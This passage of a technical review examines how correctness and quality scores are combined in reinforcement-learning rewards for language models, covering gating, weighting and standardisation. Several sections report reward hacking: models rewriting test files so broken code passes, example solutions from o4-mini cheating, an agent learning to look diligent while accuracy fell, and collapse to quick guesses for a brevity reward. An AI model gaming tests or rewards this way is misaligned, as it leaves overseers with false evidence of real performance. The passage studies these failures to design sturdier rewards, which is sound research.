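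*H²R* tested the effect of giving wrong answers credit. Its second score rates the reasoning, and its hard gate gives credit only if the final answer is correct. A 7-billion-parameter maths model reached 45.65% accuracy when trained with the hard gate, 41.30% with a softer gate and 39.13% with no gate. The share of wrong answers with a high reasoning score was 0.0% with the hard gate, 18.7% with the softer one and 34.2% with none.

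The direction of this result makes sense, but the evidence is weak. All three accuracies match whole numbers of correct answers out of 46, so the differences may amount to only two or three problems. The exact zero also looks like a result of the gate, if the paper counted the scores after the gate set them to zero.

Some versions of GRPO can limit the influence of quality in these groups. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so with a band 0.1 wide, the largest advantage in the example would be 0.0015. DAPO discards groups in which every answer gets the same score, but it keeps all-wrong groups if a quality term makes their scores differ. To discard those groups too, a developer would have to apply the filter to the correctness score C.

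*StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) clips advantages at ±3 and drops any group whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.0001. This threshold removes only groups whose rewards are nearly identical. The all-wrong group above would stay, because its standard deviation is about 0.001 even under the band.

Their reward also shows why it matters which terms are left outside the gate. A response earns 0.25 for a correct final answer and, only if that answer is correct, up to 0.86 more, mainly for intermediate results that match a reference solution. But any response that follows the required format earns 0.10, even if it is wrong. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong and one is also badly formatted. The formula gives that answer an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38, so the model learns only about formatting from this group. This is fairly harmless, but a style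 score outside the gate would be more worrying.

A related problem occurs when every answer in a group is correct. All four rules then rank the answers by quality alone, so the less well-written ones get negative advantages despite being correct. Li and colleagues prove that weakening the quality term doesn't solve this. They drop groups where every answer gets the top score. For the rest, they choose the strongest length penalty that nearly always keeps a top-scoring answer of average length at or above the group's mean reward.

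### When a model can cheat on correctness

Damani and colleagues compared a product with a sum. In their method, VARL, the quality score Q comes from a *discriminator*, a second model that learns during training to distinguish example answers from those of the model being trained. Q is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an answer is one of the examples. The discriminator scores answers without a reference. VARL's reward is C × Q, and they replaced it with C + Q on two tasks for the comparison.

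The first task was to repair short Python programs, and C was 1 if the result passed every test. Models trained on C alone tended to rewrite the whole program, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as a human programmer's. The sum worked about as well as the product, which Damani and colleagues attribute to a smooth quality score. Edits that stay close to the original program look more like human fixes, so the sum also encouraged small edits.

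In the second task, countdown code, the model must combine three or four whole numbers to reach a target. It submits both its solution and the test file, so it can cheat by changing the tests to make C equal 1 for a solution that doesn't work. Models trained first on example solutions and then on C alone had a hacking rate above 96%. VARL cut this rate to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. With the sum, models could still earn a reward for hacked solutions.

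A discriminator that recognises cheating gives Q close to 0. The product is then also close to 0, but the sum is still about 1. Under the sum, an honest attempt that fails earns only its quality score, which is about 0.5 if the discriminator can't tell it from an example. The sum therefore rewards cheating more than an honest failure, which gives a model that can't yet solve the problems an incentive to cheat.

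Here the quality score has to overrule the correctness score, the reverse of what the polished 106 °C answer required. A plain product handles both cases. The gate from *H²R* would give a hacked solution a reward of at least 0.6, and the band would give it at least 0.9. Guaranteeing a minimum reward for answers marked correct is therefore sensible when the verifier is reliable but risky when a model can fool it.

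VARL also depends on having good examples. In countdown code, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the examples and cheated in 10% of them. The method still worked, perhaps because cheating was much rarer in the examples than it became in the model's answers. Hacking rose briefly around step 30 and then fell, which fits this explanation, since cheating would distinguish the model's answers from the examples once it became common. Damani and colleagues don't claim that the method will always prevent hacking.

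Adding scores can also cause problems within the correctness score. *ToolRLA* (2026) trains models to use software tools and multiplies the parts of its correctness score. When the researchers added the parts instead, the model learned to make up for choosing the wrong tool by filling in the tool's settings well, and two of the paper's performance measures worsened by 7 and 8 points.

### When correctness is a matter of degree

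If C is always 0 or 1, a product and a gate can be exactly the same rule. Li and colleagues show this with a score that discourages long answers:

S = 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

With α = 0.33, an answer of average length gets 0.75 and one twice as long gets 0.60. A product rule multiplies the correctness score C by the quality score S. A gate can instead subtract a penalty of 1 − S from C, but only when the answer is correct. Both rules give a wrong answer a reward of 0 and a correct one a reward of S.

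Multiplying the task reward by the length score worked well in maths experiments. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 46.9% on the 2025 AIME, a maths competition, with answers averaging 8,582 tokens. Ordinary GRPO scored 44.7%, with answers averaging 12,540 tokens. When the length score was added to the reward instead, the model quickly learned to write short answers and its task reward fell, at every weight tried.

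When the main score can take any value between 0 and 1, a hard gate needs a threshold to decide which answers pass. Li and colleagues tried several thresholds while training a chat model, and all of them led to lower task rewards than ordinary GRPO and shorter answers than the original model's. Multiplying the two scores instead matched GRPO's rewards and shortened the answers less.

They blame the sudden jump at the threshold. An answer that only just passes receives the full length penalty, so it can get a lower reward than one that just fails. Another possible explanation is that the gates were stricter, since they applied the full penalty to every passing answer, while the product scales the penalty by the main score. The main score in this test was a reward model's rating, so the result is only indirect evidence about gates on a correctness score.

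*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) instead used a smooth gate to train an agent that answers questions by searching a collection of texts. The correctness term was F1, which gives partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the reference. Training on correctness alone had stalled, so Verma switched to a weighted sum of F1, a bonus for relying on the retrieved text, and penalties for excessive searching, repeated searches and malformed commands. By step 1,000 the agent had learned to look diligent. Its training reward was about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers on test questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

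The new reward was

F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (bonus − penalties)

The multiplier F1 × σ(F1) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.17 at an F1 of 0.3, 0.31 at 0.5 and 0.73 at 1. Verma argues for this smooth gate on the grounds that a hard gate is unstable near its threshold and gives an answer just below it no credit for good behaviour. But σ(F1) only rises from 0.5 to 0.73 as F1 goes from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is roughly a fixed fraction of F1, and the smooth gate is close to an ordinary product.

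The evidence for the gate is mixed. Verma reports that it stopped the hacking. But in a separate experiment, a run without the gate did worse without collapsing, so the sum was probably not the only cause of the original failure. The size of the benefit is also unclear. The best agent averaged 30.8% in one test and 23.1% in another, each with 500 questions per dataset, and Verma has not been able to explain the difference. That difference is larger than the drop in accuracy that led to the gate.

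The smooth gate also closes completely when every answer in a group has an F1 of 0. For tasks that hard, Verma recommends training on example answers first, giving more partial credit, or starting with easier questions. Gating penalties also means that an agent whose answer has an F1 of 0 gets 0 whether it searched once or fifty times, so nothing discourages wasteful searching on questions it gets wrong.

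### Gates that run the other way

A gate can also check quality first and count correctness only if the answer passes. FACTS Grounding, a test where models answer from a supplied document, needs such a gate to catch replies like the earlier one about a company that "faced challenges in Q3". That reply is supported by the document but gives the user no useful information.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version. Judges first disqualify answers that don't address the request, then check the rest against the document. The first check is a reference-free quality score, because the judges see the request and the answer but not the document. All three judge models did better at this check without the document than with it.

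The gate was lenient because it disqualified an answer only if all three judges rejected it. The error rates that Jacovi and colleagues report suggest that each judge missed between 63% and 81% of the answers it should have rejected, so the gate probably disqualified only the emptiest ones. It lowered models' scores by 1% to 5%, which moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second, behind an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

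The current version, FACTS Grounding v2, keeps the same questions but replaces the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues describe the two checks in the opposite order. The judges first decide whether the document supports the answer, and answers that don't address the request then count as inaccurate. The order doesn't affect the score because an answer must pass both checks. The rule is therefore a product of two yes-or-no scores, so passing one check can't make up for failing the other.

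A strict rule like this needs accurate judges. On 320 human-labelled answers, the two new judges agreed with the human verdict on grounding 76% and 72% of the time, while calling every answer grounded would have scored about 79%. Cheng and colleagues chose these judges with a measure that weights grounded and ungrounded answers equally, which makes sense for a judge that has to catch unsupported claims. But GPT-5 rejected 27% of the grounded answers, and under this rule a rejected answer gets no credit from that judge, however helpful it is.

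## How is the weight between correctness and quality chosen?

Developers usually pick the weight w by hand, or try a few values and keep the best one. Some fit it to human labels, change it during training, or replace it with a constraint such as a minimum accuracy. Whichever method they use, w alone is a poor measure of how much correctness counts, because that also depends on how much each score varies among the answers being compared. This variation differs from one question to the next.

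### Why a weight of 0.5 rarely means half

GRPO uses only the differences between answers in a group, so a score that varies more has more influence. A rough measure of a score's influence is its weight multiplied by its standard deviation in the group. For example, if seven of eight answers in a group are correct, the standard deviation of C is 0.33. If the standard deviation of Q is 0.1, correctness has about three times the influence of quality even when the weights are equal (w = 0.5).

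| Correct answers out of 8 | Standard deviation of C | Influence of C relative to Q, w = 0.5 | Influence of C relative to Q, w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 5 times | 45 times |
| 7 | 0.33 | 3.3 times | 30 times |
| 8 | 0 | none | none |

A developer would have to set w to 0.23 to give the two scores equal influence in the middle row. When all eight answers are correct, any differences in their combined scores come from quality alone, at any w below 1.

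The effective weight therefore drifts during training even if w stays fixed, because an improving model produces more groups in which every answer is correct. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) found in *CONCUR* that, near the end of one run, every answer had the top correctness score in 16% of the maths groups.

Correlation between the scores also matters. If wrong answers tend to be better written, the two scores partly cancel, and GRPO divides the small reward differences that remain by their small standard deviation. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) lists this among the causes of unstable training. In an extreme case, two correct answers might have quality scores of 0.02 and 0.00, and two wrong ones 1.00 and 0.98. With w = 0.5, the rewards are 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. One correct answer and one wrong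 answer get the same advantage, and the nonzero advantages come entirely from quality differences of 0.02.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two answers, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. The weight then matters only if it changes which answer has the higher reward. If one answer is plain and gives the correct boiling point, and the other is polished and gives the wrong one, every w above about 0.39 gives the correct answer an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1, and every w below it swaps them.

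Spread also matters in evaluation, where the relevant spread is between models. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time with an average quality of 0.6, and another is right 89% of the time with an average quality of 0.8. The second model scores higher whenever the weight on correctness, w, is below 0.95, so even a leaderboard that gives correctness 90% of the weight would rank it first because of its quality.

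### Standardising each score before adding

An obvious fix is to give both scores the same spread first. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed a version of GRPO that does this:

1. Within each group, subtract the mean of C from every correctness score and divide by the standard deviation of C. Do the same for Q.
2. Multiply each standardised score by its weight and add them.
3. Standardise the totals again across the whole batch of questions, so that adding more scores doesn't make the updates larger.

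In any group where both scores vary, w now sets the ratio of their influence, so a developer can choose w without knowing each judge's range, such as 0 to 1 or −3 to 3.

GDPO has done well when the scores had very different scales. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) trained an image generator on two rewards, one for faithfulness to the prompt and one for general human preference. With a plain weighted sum, the reward with the higher variance dominates, and the paper describes the weight as extremely hard to tune. Training on either reward alone made the other one worse. GDPO improved both, and it raised faithfulness more than training on faithfulness alone did.

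Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on models learning to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. The share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO.

Part of Liu and colleagues' explanation is that GRPO discards information. It gives a group of two answers with total rewards of 0 and 1 the same advantages as a group with totals of 0 and 2, though the second pair differs on both rewards. GDPO gives the second pair advantages twice as large. In their other example, which is less convincing, three answers score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. The totals are equal, so GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. With equal weights GDPO does too, because the standardised scores on the two rewards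 are exact opposites and cancel, though Liu and colleagues write that its advantages would be nonzero.

Standardising has a cost that is easy to miss. With raw scores between 0 and 1, any w above 0.5 ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. After standardising, that guarantee is gone. These are the four boiling-point answers again, with the quality ratings of 0.3, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.2 from the comparison of combination rules:

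| Answer | C, standardised | Q, standardised | Plain sum, w = 0.5 | Standardised sum, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | +1.00 | −0.82 | 0.65 | +0.09 |
| Correct and well written | +1.00 | +0.74 | 0.90 | +0.87 |
| Wrong and polished | −1.00 | +1.22 | 0.48 | +0.11 |
| Wrong and poor | −1.00 | −1.14 | 0.10 | −1.07 |

The polished wrong answer now scores slightly higher than the plain correct one. In a group of G answers, two standardised quality scores can differ by as much as √(2G), while a correct and a wrong answer may differ by only 2 on correctness. To ensure that a wrong answer never outscores a correct one, the correctness weight w must exceed √(2G)/(2 + √(2G)), which is 0.67 for groups of eight and 0.74 for groups of sixteen.

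### When standardising amplifies noise

Standardising also doesn't help when every answer in a group is correct, because it still stretches tiny differences in Q to full size. A correct answer can then be penalised more for being slightly worse on Q than a wrong answer in another group is for being wrong. Leng and colleagues work through an example with eight answers, in which correctness and a second score both have a weight of 1. If all eight are correct and one is 0.01 lower on the second score, that answer gets a combined score of −2.47. In a group with four correct and four wrong answers, where a gate removes the second score from the wrong ones, each wrong answer gets −1.87.

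In one experiment, researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths, code, instruction following and writing at once. All four tasks had a secondary reward for short answers, and writing also had one based on a reward model's score. These rewards were gated by correctness or another main score. Dropping them raised the maths result by 7.9 points but lowered the writing result by 5.3, so neither keeping nor dropping them suited every task.

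CONCUR changes the standardised secondary scores as little as possible while meeting two conditions: an answer with a higher main score can't have a lower secondary score, and all answers with the top main score must tie. On three models, it did better on average than seven other methods and than dropping the secondary rewards. But when the main score is correctness, marked 0 or 1, all correct answers get the same secondary score. The plain "206" would then get the same reward as the well-written answer, even though preferring the well-written one is one of the main reasons to use a hybrid judge.

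*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes the same amplification in a system that recommends items. The reward was the share of survey respondents who had named an item. When only one list in a group matches anything, it gets the same advantage whether 1 of 40 people named the matched item or all 40 did. A 0/1 score is much safer because its standard deviation in a mixed group of eight is always between 0.33 and 0.5, so the scaling varies by a factor of at most 1.51. One run with the fractional reward diverged, but another model trained normally once the researchers controlled the length of the lists. The paper presents the 40-fold amplification as a worst case.

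*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves in general that when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the minimum noise in its updates is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. If the noise in the scores stays the same, halving the standard deviation quadruples that minimum.

Another option is not to divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, as in Dr. GRPO. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) combines this with a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The judge is calibrated on about a thousand labelled answers so that, for example, roughly 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. If it gives eight answers probabilities between 0.97 and 0.99, the update is tiny, as it should be. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, and on problems the model mostly failed, the judge's average was 0.28 when the true accuracy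 was 0.17.

In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling test, GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy but produced no correctly formatted answers. A likely reason is scale, since the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1. Ordinary GRPO still taught the format, probably through groups where all the answers had the same correctness score and the division stretched the format differences to full size. The same amplification causes trouble with a noisy quality score, but it does little harm with a format check, which has almost no noise.

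### Choosing by hand and trying several values

Many developers just pick a number for the weight. Leng and colleagues gave every reward a weight of 1, and Agnihotri and Kapoor fixed the credit for partial progress at 0.5. Others run a sweep, training the model several times with different weights, as *Hybrid Reinforcement* did. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) swept the weight of a preference score for generated images over 1, 4, 7 and 10, while keeping the rewards for correct lettering and colour at 1. Higher weights raised the preference score and lowered the other two. Standardising each reward separately gave a better trade-off than any of these weights.

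Changing the weight sometimes has hardly any effect. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths with one reward for correctness and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25. Staying under the limit is much easier than solving the problem, so the model learned to do that first at almost any weight.

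They then gave the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With this gate, lowering the length weight made answers steadily longer, as expected. So a gate may be needed before tuning the weight is worthwhile.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, offer a simple model of why easy rewards win. Suppose a language model can either try to solve a problem, which succeeds with probability ρ, or make a quick guess that always earns the secondary reward. If no answer earns both, trying earns wρ on average and guessing earns 1 − w. Trying pays better only when

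w > 1/(1 + ρ)

A model that solves a problem half the time needs w above 0.67, and one that solves it a tenth of the time needs w above 0.91. With equal weights, guessing scores higher unless success is certain. Li, Woo and colleagues prove that in this case an idealised version of GRPO moves to guessing from any starting point.

Their experiments are consistent with this. One model was asked for the remainder when 46<sup>925</sup> is divided by 21, which is 4. After training on the sum of correctness and brevity, it replied with only "1". Lowering the brevity weight delayed the collapse in accuracy but didn't prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another. This may be because ρ in the formula differs between questions and between models. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 58.1% of problems at least once in four attempts when training rewarded brevity only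 for correct answers, compared with 22.0% when training used the sum.

A good quality rating is harder to get than a length bonus, so hybrid judges may be less exposed to this risk. The risk increases if the quality judge rates any fluent guess highly, as it did with the polished answer of 106 °C.

### A case where more weight lowered the score

In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained two language models to turn written descriptions of business processes into flowcharts. They scored each flowchart on syntax, readability and faithfulness. The syntax score was the average over 16 rules, for example that every task has one way in and one way out. The readability score came from 15 measures of complexity. The faithfulness score was the similarity to a reference flowchart, so it is the correctness term here.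 The other two scores need no reference.

They compared equal weights with versions that gave one score 60% of the reward and the others 20% each. The training method was a close relative of GRPO with four answers per group. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which they had first trained on example flowcharts:

| Reward | Syntax | Readability | Faithfulness | Valid flowcharts out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
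| No reinforcement learning | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 |
| Equal weights | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| 60% on syntax | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| 60% on readability | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| 60% on faithfulness | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |

Each version did worse than the equal-weight version on the score it emphasised. Giving syntax 60% of the reward lowered the syntax score from 0.926 to 0.662, below its level before reinforcement learning. The second model, Qwen 2.5 14B, did not collapse. Extra weight on syntax made no significant difference to its syntax score, extra weight on readability improved readability, and extra weight on faithfulness slightly reduced faithfulness.

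Rombach and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that a 60% weight makes the ranking within a group depend mostly on one score. After training on examples, Llama's flowcharts probably differed little in syntax, so the advantages were mostly noise and the model drifted. The second is that all three scores depend on the structure of the same flowchart, so optimizing for one damages the others.

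The first explanation is incomplete. If syntax scores hardly varied within a group, their effective weight would be small even at 60%, and the other two scores would determine more of the ranking. The noise explanation works only if syntax scores vary in a way unrelated to anything the model could learn.

Chance could also account for much of the result. Rombach and colleagues trained Llama with two mathematically identical but separately programmed versions of the equal-weight reward. The syntax scores were 0.926 and 0.869 with the training on examples, and 0.664 and 0.839 without it. So one of two equivalent runs with equal weights also collapsed. The significance tests cover variation between the 105 descriptions but not between training runs, and each weighting had only one run from each starting point. Rombach and colleagues recommend equal weights as the default, which is a reasonable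 place to start, but the experiment doesn't establish that the weights caused the collapse.

### Fitting the weight to human labels

If people have already rated some answers, a developer can search for the weights that best reproduce their ratings. Researchers did this in machine translation before anyone did it for language model judges. *METAMETRICS-MT* (Anugraha, Kuwanto and colleagues, 2024) combines nine metrics that compare a translation with a human one. It rescales each metric to between 0 and 1 and limits each weight to the same range. It then uses Bayesian optimization, which chooses each new set of weights based on earlier results, to try 100 sets and search for the one whose combined score correlates best with three years of expert ratings.

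Six of the nine weights came out as zero. The largest MetricX-23 metric got 1.00, XCOMET-XL got 0.27 and COMET got 0.21. Two smaller versions of MetricX-23 got zero even though they agreed well with the experts, because they added nothing to the largest one. On new translations, the mixture scored 0.725 for agreement with human ratings, just ahead of 0.721 for the best single rival. A separate mixture of reference-free metrics scored 0.681, behind rivals at 0.711 and 0.714, so fitting the weights could not make up for weaker metrics.

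Anugraha and colleagues never fitted a weight between reference-based and reference-free metrics. Their "hybrid" mode switches to the reference-free mixture when a reference is missing.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, fitted many more weights. They had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and factual accuracy, with a separate question for each attribute. The models also chose an overall winner. Cao and colleagues then ignored that overall choice and predicted the better answer from the attributes:

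P(A is better) = σ(b + w<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>87</sub>d<sub>87</sub>)

Here each *d* records which answer has more of an attribute, and *b* and the weights are fitted to the reference labels. Each judge had a separate set of weights for each of 17 datasets, fitted on three quarters of the data and tested on the rest. Average accuracy rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. The gain was 3.99 points without RM-Bench, a dataset whose clear differences in style make its labels easy to predict.

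The method needs few labels. In tests on three datasets, accuracy levelled off after 128 to 256 labelled pairs. With 256 labels per dataset, refitting the weights worked better than fine-tuning the judge for all four models tested, but with all the training data, fine-tuning worked better for three of them.

However, the fitted weights do not transfer well. Longer answers were more likely to win in the Nectar dataset but more likely to lose in PPE Best-of-K. A weight learned from one group of annotators on one type of question reflects their preferences and may be wrong for another task.

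None of the 87 attributes measures correctness against a reference, because the judges had no reference. Without one, two judges who chose different winners agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for which was more harmful. A developer with an answer key could add the verifier's result as an 88th attribute and fit its weight along with the others. If the labels are general preferences, though, the weight will reflect any tendency of the annotators to overlook errors in polished answers. Labels from people who have checked the facts would avoid this, and the natural choice would then be the weight that maximises the score's correlation with correctness.

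Even a well-fitted weight is reliable only for answers like those in the labelled data. During training, the model changes its answers in response to the reward, so the spread and errors of each score soon differ from those in that data.

### Changing the weight during training

Because the effective weight drifts, some methods adjust the nominal weight during training. The simplest use a fixed schedule. For example, *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* gradually raises the influence of a reward based on a graph of facts about an image.

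DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, is an early example of training with a quality score. It used preference rewards only briefly, late in training. Agnihotri and Kapoor note that DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because of the resources they require and the risk of reward hacking. Adding the quality score late makes sense for a hybrid judge because, early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers, and the quality score would determine which of them to reinforce. A short phase also gives the model less time to find weaknesses in the quality judge. Li, Woo and colleagues found that a low secondary weight only delays a collapse, but a delay is enough if training ends before the collapse occurs.

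Other methods set the weights from the scores. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) extends GDPO by reducing the weight of any reward the model has nearly maximised. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (2025) gives more weight to rewards that have reached a reasonable level and still separate the answers in a group. Both keep training focused on what the model can still learn. In a hybrid judge, they would also tend to shift weight from correctness to quality as accuracy rises, whether or not the quality judge is reliable enough to justify the shift.

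*When Rewards Disagree* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about videos, using rewards for accuracy, format and length and a solver that chooses their weights for each group. Compared with fixed weights that favoured accuracy, the solver cut the average answer from 931 to 579 tokens, with accuracy about the same (43.4% against 42.9%, averaged over three runs). In groups where only two of the rewards varied, the solver always gave each a weight of 0.5. A hybrid judge with just C and Q would therefore presumably get equal weights every time, and the developer would still have to choose the priority by hand.

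### Replacing the weight with a constraint

It is often easier to say how accurate a model must be than how much accuracy is worth. A developer can then ask for the highest average quality subject to a minimum average correctness *c*. The usual way to solve this is to train on

Q + λ(C − c)

and adjust λ along the way, raising it while accuracy is below *c* and lowering it when accuracy is above. At any moment this is a weighted sum with w = λ/(1 + λ). The developer chooses *c*, which has a plain meaning, and the algorithm finds the weight.

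The threshold *c* still has to be reachable. Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects 15% of correct answers, as the grader in *Beyond Case Law* did. A perfect model would then appear 85% accurate. If *c* is 0.9, the model can't reach it, so λ rises without limit and quality counts for almost nothing.

A constraint can also apply to each answer instead of the average, so that it works like a gate. CGPO (Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a mixture of judges, some rule-based and others language models, that each check for a particular kind of failure. Training favours answers that pass the checks and have a high reward-model score. Different tasks can have different judges, and some later methods set a separate threshold for each prompt.

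Constraints don't remove the danger of a secondary reward that is easy to earn. Li, Woo and colleagues report that accuracy fell substantially both when they combined rewards under constraints and when they standardised each reward before adding. The gate held up best of the rules they tested.

### What to measure before setting a weight

A developer who wants correctness to have *k* times the influence of quality in mixed groups can calculate the weight for a plain sum:

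w = *k*σ<sub>Q</sub> / (σ<sub>C</sub> + *k*σ<sub>Q</sub>)

where σ<sub>C</sub> and σ<sub>Q</sub> are the typical standard deviations within a group. With 0.33 and 0.1, a threefold influence needs a weight of 0.48. The answers have to come from the model in training, and the measurements need repeating as it improves. The share of groups in which every C is equal matters just as much, because w has no effect on the balance there. If the share is large, it is more important to decide whether quality should count in those groups at all.

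Some of the spread in Q is noise, which can be measured by scoring the same answers several times. If the quality scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.10, and repeated scores of a single answer have a standard deviation of 0.08, then 64% of the variance is noise. Standardising would amplify this noise along with the real differences. Averaging several ratings per answer reduces the noise, but not a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers. To detect bias, people have to check whether higher-scoring answers are really better, especially among correct answers, where quality has the most influence.

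The spread in C can also be misleading. If a verifier rejects 15% of correct answers at random, a group of eight correct answers has a 73% chance of containing at least one rejection. The group then looks mixed, and if only one answer is rejected, training on C alone gives that answer an advantage of −2.65. Raising w increases the effect of this error.

A sweep needs repeated runs at some weights. In the flowchart study, runs with the two identical rewards differed in syntax score by 0.057 from one starting point and by 0.175 from the other. With only one run per weight, a developer could easily mistake a difference that size for the effect of the weight.

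## Does a combined score track correctness better than its parts?

A combined score can track correctness better than its parts if the quality score contains information about correctness that the correctness score lacks. A short calculation shows when that happens. Experiments that score finished answers, with no training involved, give less guidance because most of them either compare scores with people's preferences or add correctness checks to a quality score without testing the checks alone.

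### When adding quality helps

For a large set of answers, let T be each answer's true correctness, as established by someone who looked it up. T, the correctness score C and the quality score Q are each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the correlation between any two of them is the average of their product. Let r<sub>C</sub> be the correlation between C and T, r<sub>Q</sub> the correlation between Q and T, and r<sub>CQ</sub> the correlation between C and Q.

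The combined score is S = wC + (1 − w)Q. The average of S × T is wr<sub>C</sub> + (1 − w)r<sub>Q</sub>, and the variance of S is w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)r<sub>CQ</sub>. Dividing the average by the square root of the variance gives the correlation between the combined score and the truth:

r<sub>S</sub> = (wr<sub>C</sub> + (1 − w)r<sub>Q</sub>) / √(w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)r<sub>CQ</sub>)

With all the weight on correctness, this is just r<sub>C</sub>. Now add a small amount of quality, *b* units of weight for each unit on correctness. The top of the fraction becomes r<sub>C</sub> + *b*r<sub>Q</sub> and the square root becomes roughly 1 + *b*r<sub>CQ</sub>, so

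r<sub>S</sub> ≈ r<sub>C</sub> + *b*(r<sub>Q</sub> − r<sub>C</sub>r<sub>CQ</sub>)

Adding quality therefore improves the combined score's correlation with the truth only if r<sub>Q</sub> > r<sub>C</sub> × r<sub>CQ</sub>. The product r<sub>C</sub> × r<sub>CQ</sub> is the correlation Q would have with the truth if the two were related only through C. If the condition fails and C is the better of the two scores, putting more weight on quality lowers the combined score's correlation. With a perfect verifier, C and T are identical, so r<sub>Q</sub> equals r<sub>CQ</sub> and adding quality cannot help.

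Suppose C has a correlation of 0.7 with the truth and Q has a correlation of 0.3. The table shows the combined score's correlation with the truth for three amounts of overlap between C and Q.

| Weight on correctness, w | r<sub>CQ</sub> = 0.1 | r<sub>CQ</sub> = 0.3 | r<sub>CQ</sub> = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

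At an overlap of 0.5, the quality score would need a correlation with correctness above 0.35 to improve the combined score. Its correlation is 0.3, so giving it any positive weight lowers the combined score's correlation with correctness, even though well-written answers are more often correct. At an overlap of 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.07, so adding quality can help. The best ratio of the weight on C to the weight on Q is (r<sub>C</sub> − r<sub>Q</sub>r<sub>CQ</sub>) to (r<sub>Q</sub> − r<sub>C</sub>r<sub>CQ</sub>). At this lower overlap, that is about 2.9 to 1 and gives a correlation of 0.74. Equal weights give 0.67, which is worse than using C alone.

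These weights apply to standardised scores. For raw scores, each weight has to be divided by that score's standard deviation.

The exact weight matters little near the best value. In the low-overlap case, any w from 0.65 to 0.85 gives at least 0.73. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) reports a similar result for a mixture of a language model judge, fuzzy string matching and BLEU, which measures word overlap. On 100 human-labelled items, moving the judge's weight by 0.2 in either direction changed the mixture's accuracy measure by less than 0.5%, while raising BLEU's weight lowered it steadily.

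A higher correlation doesn't mean that quality has repaired the correctness score's mistakes. Take the four boiling-point answers again, with the crude script that accepts only the exact string "206", and combine its verdicts with the first set of quality ratings at the best possible weights:

| Answer | C (exact match) | Q | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 1 | 0.4 | +1.42 |
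| Correct and well written | 0 | 0.9 | 0.00 |
| Wrong and polished | 0 | 0.9 | 0.00 |
| Wrong and poor | 0 | 0.1 | −1.42 |

The correlation with correctness rises from 0.58 to 0.71, but the correct answer that the script rejected still ties with the polished wrong one. All of the gain comes from ranking the poor wrong answer below both.

A developer can estimate the three correlations from a sample of answers that people have checked for correctness. By a standard power calculation, about 75 answers would usually be enough to detect that adding the quality score helps in the low-overlap case. Detecting that it hurts in the high-overlap case would take about 1,200, because the effect is much smaller.

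The correlations should also be measured on a sample that matches how the score will be used. If the score will be used to pick the best of several answers to one question, the correlations need to be computed among answers to the same question. Easy questions tend to get answers that are both correct and well written, so quality can correlate with correctness across a whole test even if it doesn't separate right from wrong answers to any single question.

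### RUBER: a hybrid that tracks satisfaction

RUBER, a 2017 dialogue metric, is the clearest case of a hybrid that beat both its parts. Tao and colleagues built it from two scorers, neither of which needs human ratings for training.

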